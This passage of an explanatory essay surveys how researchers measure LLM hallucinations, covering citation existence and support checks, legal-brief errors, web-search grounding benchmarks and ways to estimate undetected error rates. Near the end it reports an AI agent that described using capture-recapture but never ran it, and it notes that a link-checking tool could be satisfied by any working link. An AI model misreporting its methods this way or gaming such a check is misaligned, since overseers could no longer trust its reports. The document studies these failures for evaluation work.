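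Giving every model the same prompts removes only part of the problem. The models still differ in which details they mention and how they phrase them, as the two Llama models did with the Debian book. If a cautious model repeats the best-known facts about a person, the evaluator will find support for nearly all of them, while a model that adds accurate but little-known details will lose points for some.

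Whether evidence can be found for a claim depends on the kind of writing as well as the subject. When Song and colleagues examined 80 of GPT-4o's claims, the supported ones resembled sentences from an encyclopedia. The unsupported ones often connected two facts or made a judgment that would take many documents to establish, such as whether Germany is keeping its competitive edge. Such claims can be true and useful, but there may be no page that states them directly.

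Scores therefore tend to favour familiar, well-documented subjects. Wikipedia had articles on only 57 percent of the subjects that gpt-5-mini raised in Saeed and Razniewski's study, and it covers women and the Global South less fully than men and Western countries. For subjects without an article, Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 selected websites, including government sites and academic publishers. Where they found usable evidence, it supported 57.6 percent of the claims, compared with 68.4 percent for subjects on Wikipedia. The model may know less about these subjects, or the websites may document them less fully. It is impossible to tell which from the verdicts alone, and the same problem would arise if a biography of a little-known Kenyan scientist scored lower than one of Einstein.

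## What checks on citations, links and quotations catch and miss

A citation should make grading easier, because the grader can go straight to the source the model named instead of searching the web for evidence. But the grader has several things to check about a citation, and the quickest checks reveal the least about the cited claim.

### Five checks, from easy to hard

Suppose the chatbot had added a link to every citation in its reply about cavrelin. A grader could ask five questions about each one:

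1. *Does the source exist?* The invented trial by Hartmann and Osei fails this check. A search for the title in a database of papers takes seconds.
2. *Does the link open?* A program can request the page and record whether it loads. A link can be dead even though the paper exists, and a working link can lead to the wrong paper.
3. *Is the source on the topic?* Lindqvist's paper passes, because it is about cavrelin. The title and first paragraph are usually enough to tell.
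4. *Does the source support the claim?* Lindqvist's paper fails, but the grader needs the full text to find that out.
5. *Does it support the claim at full strength?* If the chatbot cited a trial of people under 50 for the sentence "It prevents attacks in adults of every age", the trial would support only part of it. The grader has to compare the people, doses and degree of certainty in the claim with those in the source.

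A grader who has the full text of a source can easily search it for the quoted words. But the text may be hard to get, and an accurate quotation can still mislead if the next sentence in the source qualifies it.

All five checks compare a claim with a source; they don't test whether the claim is true. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that put the effectiveness of mRNA vaccines against symptomatic Covid-19 at about 91 percent. The figure was roughly right, but the citation led to an eye study with no mention of vaccines. A claim can also match its source exactly and be false because the source is wrong.

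### Why so many audits count missing sources

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies citations because they are a "uniquely verifiable object". A program can look up a cited title the same way whether the paper is about physics or law, while an expert might need hours to judge one sentence in a paper's discussion. The researchers could therefore audit 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host research before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

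They searched for each title in two large databases. A language model then discarded references to non-academic sources and repaired titles that the software had extracted badly, and the researchers looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar. Some references had no match even in papers written before ChatGPT, because of formatting problems or because the databases did not cover the source. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier rate as a baseline and attributed only the increase to language models. In simplified form:

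Hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

If 1.0 percent of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4 percent had none in 2025, the estimated share of invented references would be 0.4 percent, but nobody would know which references were invented. The actual estimates for August 2025 were 0.21 percent for bioRxiv, 0.27 percent for PubMed Central, 0.39 percent for arXiv and 1.91 percent for SSRN. The researchers estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, assuming that the trends would continue to the end of the year.

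They consider this estimate conservative, partly because it covers only titles that don't exist. They also say that real papers cited for claims they don't make are more common and harder to detect. No database lets a program look up what each paper shows.

Most other recent audits also check whether cited works exist, judging by the list in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research. One of them, *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), covers more than 17,000 papers from language technology conferences. The number of papers with hallucinated references rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. These are minimum figures because the researchers checked by hand only the references that a program had flagged.

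Even checking whether a cited paper exists is harder than it sounds. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compare Zhao and colleagues' audit with one that Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. Topaz and colleagues found a little over 4,000 fabricated references in biomedical papers from about three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number (permanent identifiers for papers) and confirmed suspicious ones by hand, so they probably missed many. Zhao and colleagues' estimate includes any increase in unmatched titles, whatever the cause.

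Badalova and Mayr also tested five reference-checking programs on 104 references, of which 33 had problems such as invented titles, wrong authors or faulty identifiers. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged 20 sound references and missed 15 faulty ones. A person would still have to check every reference these programs flag.

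Even a careful check cannot always establish whether a citation is real. For *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) had four models write 17,443 citations without web access. Their software could not confirm or reject 36 to 61 percent of the citations, depending on the model and its instructions. The researchers checked 35 of these unresolved citations by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and four were real, but they could not settle the other 15.

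Editors and reviewers often don't make the easy check, so errors they could have caught still reach readers. Zhao and colleagues compared bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the published versions and found that 85 percent of those references were still there. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98 percent of the papers in the *Lancet* audit.

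### Dead links, and links to the wrong paper

A link may fail to open because the model invented the address or because the page has since disappeared. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by looking up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The paper covers ten systems, including two deep research agents, which search the web many times and then write a long report with citations. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of all links failed to open, and 3 to 13 percent of all links also had no archived copy, so those pages probably never existed.

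Checking whether a dead link has an archived copy helps a developer find the cause. About 10 percent of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent were dead, but roughly two thirds of those had once been real pages, which suggests an outdated search index. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models had an archived copy, which suggests that the models made up the addresses. The method is imperfect, since a real but obscure page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

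Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that tests links, so the models could replace bad ones before finishing an answer. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another 10 to 20 percent of links remained unclassified, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. This repair is easy and useful, but the tool only requests the page without reading it. A model could replace a dead link with a link to any page that opens, and the measured rate would improve just as much.

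Jeong's study shows how much an audit can miss if it stops at this point. Three freely downloadable models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) used biomedical databases to research unsolved medical questions, and gave 4,863 citations. Only about 35, or 0.7 percent, had an identifier that matched no record. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because the software recorded papers as missing when busy databases temporarily refused its requests.

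A judge model then compared each claim with the title and abstract of the real source cited for it, and found that 15.9 percent of 4,649 citations to real sources did not support their claims. A second judge model, from a different developer, found that 10.6 percent did not. By these figures, for every citation to a source that didn't exist, 14 to 21 cited a real source that didn't support the claim. An existence check would have passed more than 99 percent of the citations.

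The rate of unsupported citations is uncertain because people without medical training who checked a sample flagged fewer than the judges did, and Jeong has not yet had experts check the citations. But even a rate of 5 percent would be about seven times the rate of missing sources.

### Invented cases and misdescribed cases

Courts encounter both kinds of error. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 and, according to the legal technology company Vaquill, 2,184 on 10 October. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford explains that Charlotin separates fabricated cases from false quotations, misrepresentations of real cases, and uses of cases that other courts have since overturned.

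*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York lawsuit, became famous for the invented cases in a brief that lawyers had prepared with ChatGPT. Charlotin's entry records ten instances of fabricated case law, but also one false quotation and seven instances of misrepresented case law. For *Matter of Matos*, decided in New York in November 2025, Charlotin records three misrepresentations and no invented cases, so a clerk who only looked up the case names would have found nothing wrong. The court publicly censured the lawyer.

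Fabricated citations were the most common type of incident up to December 2025 in an analysis on the website Social Science Space, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. This ranking may not reflect how common the errors are in court filings, because it includes only errors that someone noticed. A lawyer can detect an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real case to see that a filing misrepresents it. Courts have an advantage over scientific journals here because the opposing lawyer has a reason to read the case.

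Even when AI legal research tools search real case law, someone still needs to read the cited cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. It also mentions a new US court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Checking that an authority is accurately cited can take far longer than checking that it exists.

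Fixing known errors is no substitute for checking the final text. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a news report, describes a lawyer whose clerk caught several fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

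### What web search improves

A model that can search the web should invent fewer sources, but it may still misreport the ones it finds. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure. The benchmark has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims.

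Outside programming, the judge extracts claims that come with a citation and looks for the source. It can download whole web pages and PDFs, and it selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then gives two verdicts. A reference failure means that the source does not exist or that its details are wrong. A content-grounding failure means that the source does not support what the model attributed to it. In one example, a model wrote that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation was correct, but SimpleQA's rules exclude questions whose answers change over time.

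Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims about research papers. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0 percent of the reference verdicts and 87.9 percent of the content verdicts. The students agreed with each other on 93.5 and 92.5 percent, respectively. This suggests the judge is less reliable on content, though the sample came from only ten answers. SAFE, which uses only search-result extracts, matched the students on 81.8 percent of the content verdicts, so using full pages seems to help.

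The table shows the results for questions about research papers, as percentages of the claims checked. The ratio is content-grounding failures divided by reference failures. The last column shows the percentage of claims that had a correct reference but unsupported content, calculated by subtracting the percentage with reference failures from the percentage with either failure.

| Model | Reference failures | Content-grounding failures | Ratio | Correct reference, unsupported content |
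|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 2.2 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 4.2 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | 2.6 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 8.1 | 46.2 |

Search reduced reference failures by a larger proportion than content-grounding failures. Reference failures fell by 82 percent for Opus 4.5 and 77 percent for GPT-5.2, while content-grounding failures fell by 65 and 30 percent. In percentage points, however, Opus 4.5's content-grounding failures fell more than its reference failures, by 54 points compared with 32, and both kinds fell by about 22 points for GPT-5.2. The ratio of content-grounding to reference failures rose because reference failures started from a lower level and came close to zero. This rise does not establish that errors moved from one kind to the other.

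The last column is more useful to a reader who checks only that sources exist. With GPT-5.2, that reader would miss 47 unsupported claims in every 100 claims without search and 46 with it. More references were correct with search, so the share of correct references with unsupported content fell from about 66 to 49 percent. With Opus 4.5, that share fell from 74 to 24 percent.

Opus 4.5 may have had an easier task because of the sources it chose. Fan and colleagues observed that it cited more encyclopedias than GPT, which cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so GPT may often have been describing papers it had not read in full.

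Search helped more in some fields than in others. On legal questions, the share of claims with either failure fell with search from 44.8 to 33.0 percent for Opus 4.5 but rose from 33.5 to 35.6 percent for GPT-5.2. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may well do better, since GPT-5.2 clearly improved on GPT-5 in the same study.

### Working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied three of the five checks to web reports by 14 models: whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links opened and at least 80 percent of pages were on topic. The share that passed the fact check ranged from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

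Whether a link works is a poor guide to whether the linked page supports the claim. Across all 14 models, the correlation between the share of links that open and the share that pass the fact check is 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without two weaker models that did badly on both checks, OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick, it falls to 0.21. More than 98 percent of links opened for both GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest and highest fact-check scores among the 11. When nearly every link opens, checking links can reveal little about which model cites more accurately.

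The topic check may be a better guide. Its correlation with the fact check is 0.58 among the 11 models from the three large developers, but that is too few models to give much confidence in the figure.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. When the limit rose from two calls to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that passed the fact check fell from 78.6 to 16.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80.0 to 57.9 percent. The average fall was 42 percentage points. Scores on the link and topic checks stayed above 92 percent, so someone who monitored only those two checks would not have noticed the decline.

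The researchers suggest that models lose track of which fact came from which source as they gather more material. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern inside three freely available research systems. The components that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of the sentences sampled, while a component that summarized all the documents from a search at once made mistakes in 62 percent. These mistakes include missing or incomplete citations as well as unsupported statements, so they are not directly comparable with Onweller and colleagues' failures.

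The decline may have other causes. A report written after two searches probably contains fewer and simpler claims than one written after 150. The scoring rules may also penalize long reports. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues' software applies it to all the preceding uncited sentences, including any it wasn't meant to support. The judge also checks each source separately, so a sentence that needs two sources together could fail against both.

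The judge may also have received too little of each page. For the topic check, Onweller and colleagues cut the source text to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They do not mention a cut for the fact check, but if they applied the same one, the judge would have missed most of a typical page. Wan and colleagues found that a typical page is about 7,000 words long. Any claim from further down the page would then have failed, because the judge marked facts as unsupported if they were absent from the text.

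Two results suggest that truncation alone would not explain so many failures. Jeong repeated the support check on 149 citations with the full text of the papers, and 16.1 percent failed, about the same as with only titles and abstracts. Fan and colleagues' judge, which could choose passages from anywhere in a document, still found content-grounding failures in 51.6 percent of the claims GPT-5.2 made with search. But both studies used different sources and questions from Onweller and colleagues, so neither can show how much truncation would have changed that study's results. The best test would be to repeat the fact check on the same citations with complete pages.

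### When a source supports part of a claim

A yes-or-no check treats a source that supports most of a claim in the same way as one that fully supports it or one that doesn't support it at all. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, used three grades instead: 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. They published the average grade and the share of citations with full support for four research systems. The average equals the share with full support minus the share with none, so the other two shares can be calculated from their figures:

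| System | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI's system ranks first and Gemini's last if only full support counts, but the two swap places if partial support counts too. The systems are from 2025 and a language model graded them, but the swap shows that a ranking can depend on how the evaluation treats claims that are too strong for their sources.

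The choice has an even larger effect on Jeong's results. In the paper's main table, 37.4 percent of real citations fully supported the claim and 46.7 percent partly supported it. If partial support counted as a failure, the failure rate would rise from 15.9 to 62.6 percent. Elsewhere the paper puts partial support at 28.1 percent, which would make the failure rate 44 percent. Some of this partial support may be full support that the judge missed because it had only the abstract. But counting all of it as a pass would also pass overstated claims, such as the one about adults of every age.

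## Estimating the errors that no check has found

Evaluators cannot count the errors that their checks miss, but they can sometimes estimate how many there are. Every method of estimation depends on an assumption about those errors. A simple model makes these assumptions easier to examine.

### A model of the hidden rate

An evaluator can sort the claims in a set of answers into classes, such as claims that cite a source, plain facts and interpretations. Three numbers describe each class:

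- w, its share of all the claims;
- e, the share of its claims that are false;
- d, the probability that the evaluation catches a false claim in the class.

The evaluation either catches a false claim or misses it. Adding up over the classes gives two rates:

- Measured error rate = sum of w × e × d
- Hidden rate = sum of w × e × (1 − d)

The probability d covers every stage of the evaluation, so a false claim that the extractor skips counts as missed. The model does not account for true claims that the grader wrongly rejects, so an evaluator would first have to remove them from the measured rate.

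Suppose a chatbot's answers contain 100 claims, of which 20 name a checkable artifact, 50 state plain facts and 30 are interpretive, such as explanations of causes. After the developer trains a new version, the share of false claims falls from 10 to 2 percent for artifacts and from 10 to 5 percent for plain facts, but rises from 20 to 26 percent for interpretive claims. The table shows expected numbers of errors, so some are fractions.

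| Class | Claims | d | False, old version | Caught, old version | False, new version | Caught, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | 20 | 0.95 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Plain facts | 50 | 0.7 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Interpretive | 30 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 7.8 | 0.78 |
| Total | 100 | | 13 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 2.91 |

The measured error rate falls by half, from 6 to 2.9 percent, but the number of false claims falls by only 18 percent, from 13 to 10.7. The hidden rate rises from 7 to 7.8 percent.

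The measured rate barely reflects the extra interpretive errors. If the share of interpretive claims that were false had stayed at 20 percent, the grader would have caught 2.7 errors instead of 2.9.

A change in what the chatbot writes about can mislead in the same way. Suppose the error rates stay the same, but interpretive claims replace 20 of the 50 plain facts. The answers now contain 15 false claims instead of 13, and the grader catches 5 instead of 6.

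The evaluator can count the claims in each class and the errors caught, but those counts aren't enough to separate the error rate e from the detection rate d. Among 30 interpretive claims, a grader would catch 0.6 errors on average whether 20 percent were false and it caught a tenth of them, or 2 percent were false and it caught them all.

### Scaling up from the errors found

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of caught errors by a fixed ratio. If a careful study of the old version had found 13 errors for every 6 the grader caught, the evaluator might multiply later counts by 13/6. For the new version this gives 6.3 errors, but the actual number is 10.7. The method assumes that detectable and undetectable errors rise and fall in proportion, but in this example training has changed the ratio between them.

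The ratio also varies between real systems. On HalluHard's research questions, models made about 2 to 8 content-grounding failures for each reference failure.

Legal citations show why a trend in one kind of error may not predict other kinds well. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced. The share of citations that referred to a non-existent case, or whose case name and reference did not match, fell from around 25 percent for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 percent for GPT-4o models from mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1.

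Liu and colleagues call these figures a conservative lower bound because the figures exclude real cases cited for something the court never said. Those errors may not have followed the same trend as invented cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 citations each, while the median for GPT-4o models was as low as 105. A lawyer might notice from memory that a brief misdescribes a landmark case, but would have to look up an obscure one. The chance of detecting a misdescribed case has therefore probably fallen.

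### Reporting a range

An evaluator can avoid assuming a ratio by reporting the lowest and highest error rates consistent with the verdicts. For VeriScore's 320 hand-checked claims, that range was 2.8 to 45 percent. The range covers only extracted claims, so it sets no limit on errors elsewhere in the answers.

An evaluator can seldom tell from such a range whether a new version is better. If the next version's range were 2 to 30 percent, its true error rate could still be higher than the old one's. The evaluator can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the inconclusive claims. If the sample showed that 20 to 40 percent of all 135 inconclusive claims were false, the range for the whole set would shrink to 11 to 20 percent.

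Reading more search results might settle a few more claims. Song and colleagues found that the first result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6 percent of the time. Results six to nine did so 27 to 29 percent of the time, and the tenth only 13.3 percent. Many of the later results presumably repeat what an earlier one established.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure a checker's detection rate, d, is to plant known errors and count how many it finds. If it finds 80 of 100 planted errors, d is about 0.8. If it then finds 40 natural errors of the same kind, the estimated total of natural errors is 40/0.8, or 50.

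Liu and colleagues built a test of this sort with 1,300 entries. A thousand are excerpts from briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a court decided. Several models then searched for the errors as agents, with up to 30 steps to look up cases and read rulings. The table shows the percentage of each kind of error that two of these models found.

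| Error | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | 97.1 | 94.1 |
| The quotation is altered | 82.6 | 32.6 |
| The ruling is misstated | 84.0 | 49.6 |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2 | 25.5 |

The two models look almost equally good at detecting invented cases, but GPT-5 is far ahead on quotations and misstated rulings. A single overall detection rate would therefore leave out most of what an evaluator needs to know. GPT-5 found 82.8 percent of the errors overall (its recall), but that figure depends on how many errors of each kind the researchers included.

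The agents scored low on page numbers more because they lacked access to the official numbers than because the errors were subtle. For many cases, those numbers are available only in commercial databases, which the agents could not search. GPT-5 also reached its limit of 30 steps on 37 percent of the test excerpts, and in an analysis of errors it had missed, a quarter were due to running out of steps.

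GPT-5 also flagged many sound passages. Only 47.6 percent of its flags were correct, which lowered its F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, to 60.5 percent. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the total number of errors by dividing the raw number of flags by the recall. In ordinary briefs, where errors are much rarer than in the test, an even larger share of the flags would probably be false alarms.

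Some of the apparent false alarms turned out to be real errors. GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, including "Gieg v. DRR" for "Gieg v. DDR". Liu and colleagues had assumed the originals were correct, and then amended the answer key.

The main weakness of this method is that planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Liu and colleagues altered only citations they could find in CourtListener, a free database that lacked 2,854 of the 27,949. Newer models tend to cite lesser-known cases, which are more likely to be missing from the database, so the researchers describe their test as a lower bound on how hard real checking is.

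Researchers can plant overstated conclusions as well as wrong references. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a test with 145 errors in scientific manuscripts. In one, "performs comparably to prior methods" became "consistently surpasses all prior methods". A careful reader can catch this because it contradicts results elsewhere in the manuscript. A false explanation for the fall in migraine emergencies is harder to use in such a test, because the researchers would need to know the real cause and the checker would need some evidence of it.

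Natural errors avoid the problem of artificial ones, but a test can include only those that someone has already found. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested checkers on errors that the papers' own authors had described. Such a test would omit any kind of error that nobody notices, and the measured detection rate would be too high.

Evaluators should measure how often errors are detected, even errors that look simple. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put deliberate mistakes into a table of information from ten sources and had a language model review it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates, which are among the easiest errors to check. It also missed swapped columns and rows that had left 40 cells with the wrong contents, and it cited page numbers as the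 source of those contents. The test was small, and newer models should do better.

A checker can report the correct number of errors without finding the right ones. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes a proofreading test in which GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99 out of 1 when the prompt gave a number to expect. Its score for identifying the errors stayed at 0.20. Evaluators should keep the number of planted errors secret and match each reported error to a planted one.

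### Comparing two checkers

An evaluator with no answer key can compare the lists of two checkers. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second checker found half of the first one's 40. If it also found half of all the errors, its 30 imply a total of 60:

Estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the checkers found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations.

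The calculation assumes that the second checker is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first checker found it. This is often false when the checkers are two language models that read the same search results. If the answers contain another 40 false causal claims that neither model can detect, the true total is 100, but the estimate is still 60.

The assumption can fail even if the checkers never influence each other, because some errors are easier for both to find. Suppose two graders with the detection probabilities in the earlier table check 10,000 claims from each version, with the same proportions as in that example. For the old version, each grader would catch about 600 of the 1,300 errors, about 430 of them caught by both, and the estimate would be about 830. For the new version, the estimate would be about 510, when the true number is 1,070. The estimate would therefore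 fall by 39 percent, although the true number fell by only 18 percent.

Estimating each class separately would correct this if the graders were independent within each class. Of the old version's 600 false interpretive claims, each grader would catch about 60, and both would catch about 6 of the same ones, so the estimate would be 60 × 60 / 6 = 600, which is correct. But if the overlap happened by chance to be 3 or 10, the estimate would be 1,200 or 360. The method therefore needs a very large sample when graders catch only a small share of the errors.

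The formula can also overestimate the number of errors when the checkers have different strengths. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how cancer research papers presented their results. GPT-5 also found four, but only one of them, a miscalculated percentage, was among those the human had found. Together they found seven different errors, while the formula gives an estimate of 4 × 4 / 1, or 16. The small overlap may reflect different skills as much as many undiscovered errors, since the human caught faulty Venn diagrams that GPT-5 missed.

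False alarms also raise the estimate. The two judges of Reddit Answers marked 28.8 and 11.0 percent of the claims as unsupported, with 8.7 percent marked by both. The formula would put the total at 36 percent. But some of the claims marked by only one judge may be sound, and each of those makes the estimate larger. An evaluator has to confirm the errors on both lists before using the formula.

### What an expert audit costs

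Experts with enough time and access can estimate the rate of undetected errors by checking a random sample, without assuming much about how the grader works. They should draw the sample from the answers themselves, because extracted claims leave out whatever the extractor skipped.

The experts can skip the errors that the grader has already caught, which leaves 94 of the old version's 100 claims in the invented example. If experts checked 200 claims of this remaining kind and found 15 false, the estimated rate of hidden errors would be 0.94 × 15/200, or 7 percent of all claims, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. At one hour per claim, the audit would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one expert's time.

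Comparing two versions takes much longer. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise in the hidden rate from 7 to 7.8 percent, experts would need to check about 17,000 randomly chosen claims from each version. If they checked only interpretive claims, where the share of false ones rises from 20 to 26 percent, they would need about 770 per version, or roughly 1,500 hours in all. Few developers would pay for this with every release. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* calls the cost of recruiting experts "daunting" and uses language models as judges instead.

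An audit can find many errors that a simpler check misses. Liu and colleagues took the 300 statements about court decisions in their test from an older dataset, which had labelled a statement as hallucinated if two answers from the same model disagreed, and as sound otherwise. It had labelled 115 of the 300 as sound. When they checked all 300 against Westlaw, a commercial legal database, they could confirm only 42 as accurate, so at least 73 of the 115 could not be confirmed. The sample deliberately favoured statements labelled as sound, so it does not give a general error rate, but the comparison shows that consistency can be a poor substitute for accuracy, since a model may repeat its mistake.

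Experts miss errors as well. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a study in which specialists with PhD-level knowledge checked claims from AI-written research reports. A quarter of the claims they checked had known answers, and the researchers hid these among the rest. Four out of five of the hidden claims were unsupported, and many were real sentences that the researchers had altered to introduce faulty reasoning or other errors. The researchers concluded that experts do not verify claims reliably in such conditions.

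An evaluator can use hidden test claims to correct for errors that the experts miss. If the auditors in the invented example caught only 80 percent of false claims, the 15 errors they found would imply about 19 actual errors, and the hidden rate would be nearly 9 percent. This correction again assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the natural ones.

### What readers notice

A developer might also estimate errors from user complaints, since millions of people read a chatbot's answers at no cost to the developer. But complaints are a useful guide only if readers notice errors, and two recent studies suggest that readers often trust a chatbot when it is wrong.

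PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian news report from July 2026, describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro. The 3,132 participants answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Those who received AI advice, which was regularly wrong, answered correctly a third as often as those without it and were more than twice as confident.

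Few people remember such details, so the participants had little basis for rejecting the advice. A football historian would presumably do better. But most patients asking about cavrelin are in the same position as the participants, because people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know.

The tone of an answer also affects how much people trust it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports a study by Liao and Sundar in which users trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". If a developer made a chatbot friendlier, complaints could therefore fall even if its accuracy did not improve. The researchers also found that verification tools can make users more sceptical, so complaints might rise when a developer adds a button for checking sources.

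### Worlds in which every fact is known

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown truth by controlling the facts a model is trained on. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, trained models from scratch on a database of facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and the name of a song. Given the subject and relation, a model had to supply the object. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects in the training data.

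For a fixed set of facts, larger models trained for longer made fewer errors. With the smallest dataset, the best models still made errors on about 5 percent of the facts they had seen, and every model got at least half of the unseen facts wrong.

Hron and colleagues then trained a separate detector for each model to recognise its errors. The detectors' accuracy generally rose with the size of the model, but accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. If only 5 percent of a model's answers are wrong, a detector that flags nothing is 95 percent accurate. The researchers therefore used the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors found. By this measure, detectors did worse on larger models. The researchers concluded that larger models make fewer errors, but that those errors are harder to detect.

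That conclusion is less secure than it looks. Hron and colleagues write that their measure does not depend on how common hallucinations are, but the share of correct flags does. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of false answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are false, it makes 400 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, so 94 percent of its flags are correct. If only 50 are false, it makes 40 correct flags and about 48 wrong ones, so 46 percent are correct, even though d, the probability of catching an error, is still 0.8.

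Larger models could therefore have scored worse just because their errors were rarer. Hron and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance strongly affected their detectors and that they did not adjust for it separately. A fairer test would give every detector equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The result is weak evidence that d itself falls, but it still matters to anyone who uses a detector, because more of its flags will be false alarms as models improve.

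The study is also old and narrow. Its largest model had 1.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the only errors it examined were failures to recall a fact that appeared word for word in the training data. None involved misreading a source or giving a false cause.

Closed worlds can also test estimation methods. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a task in which an AI agent had to use small samples to estimate how many different documents three overlapping collections held. The instructions specified capture-recapture. The agent named the method but never ran it. Instead, it scaled up from a small sample, and its estimate was about a tenth of the true total of 1,505. Anyone who saw only the agent's description of its method might have trusted the estimate, but the designers knew the true total and could see how far off it was.

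### An impossibility theorem

If detection keeps falling short in practice, it is natural to ask whether a perfect detector is possible at all. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that for most sets of possible facts it is not, if the detector learns only from true statements. Their set-up works as follows:

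1. There is a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. One of them is the real world, but the detector does not know which.
2. The detector receives true statements one at a time, in any order. Every true statement eventually appears.
3. After each statement, the detector can ask whether particular statements are true in particular worlds, and whether the language model produces them.
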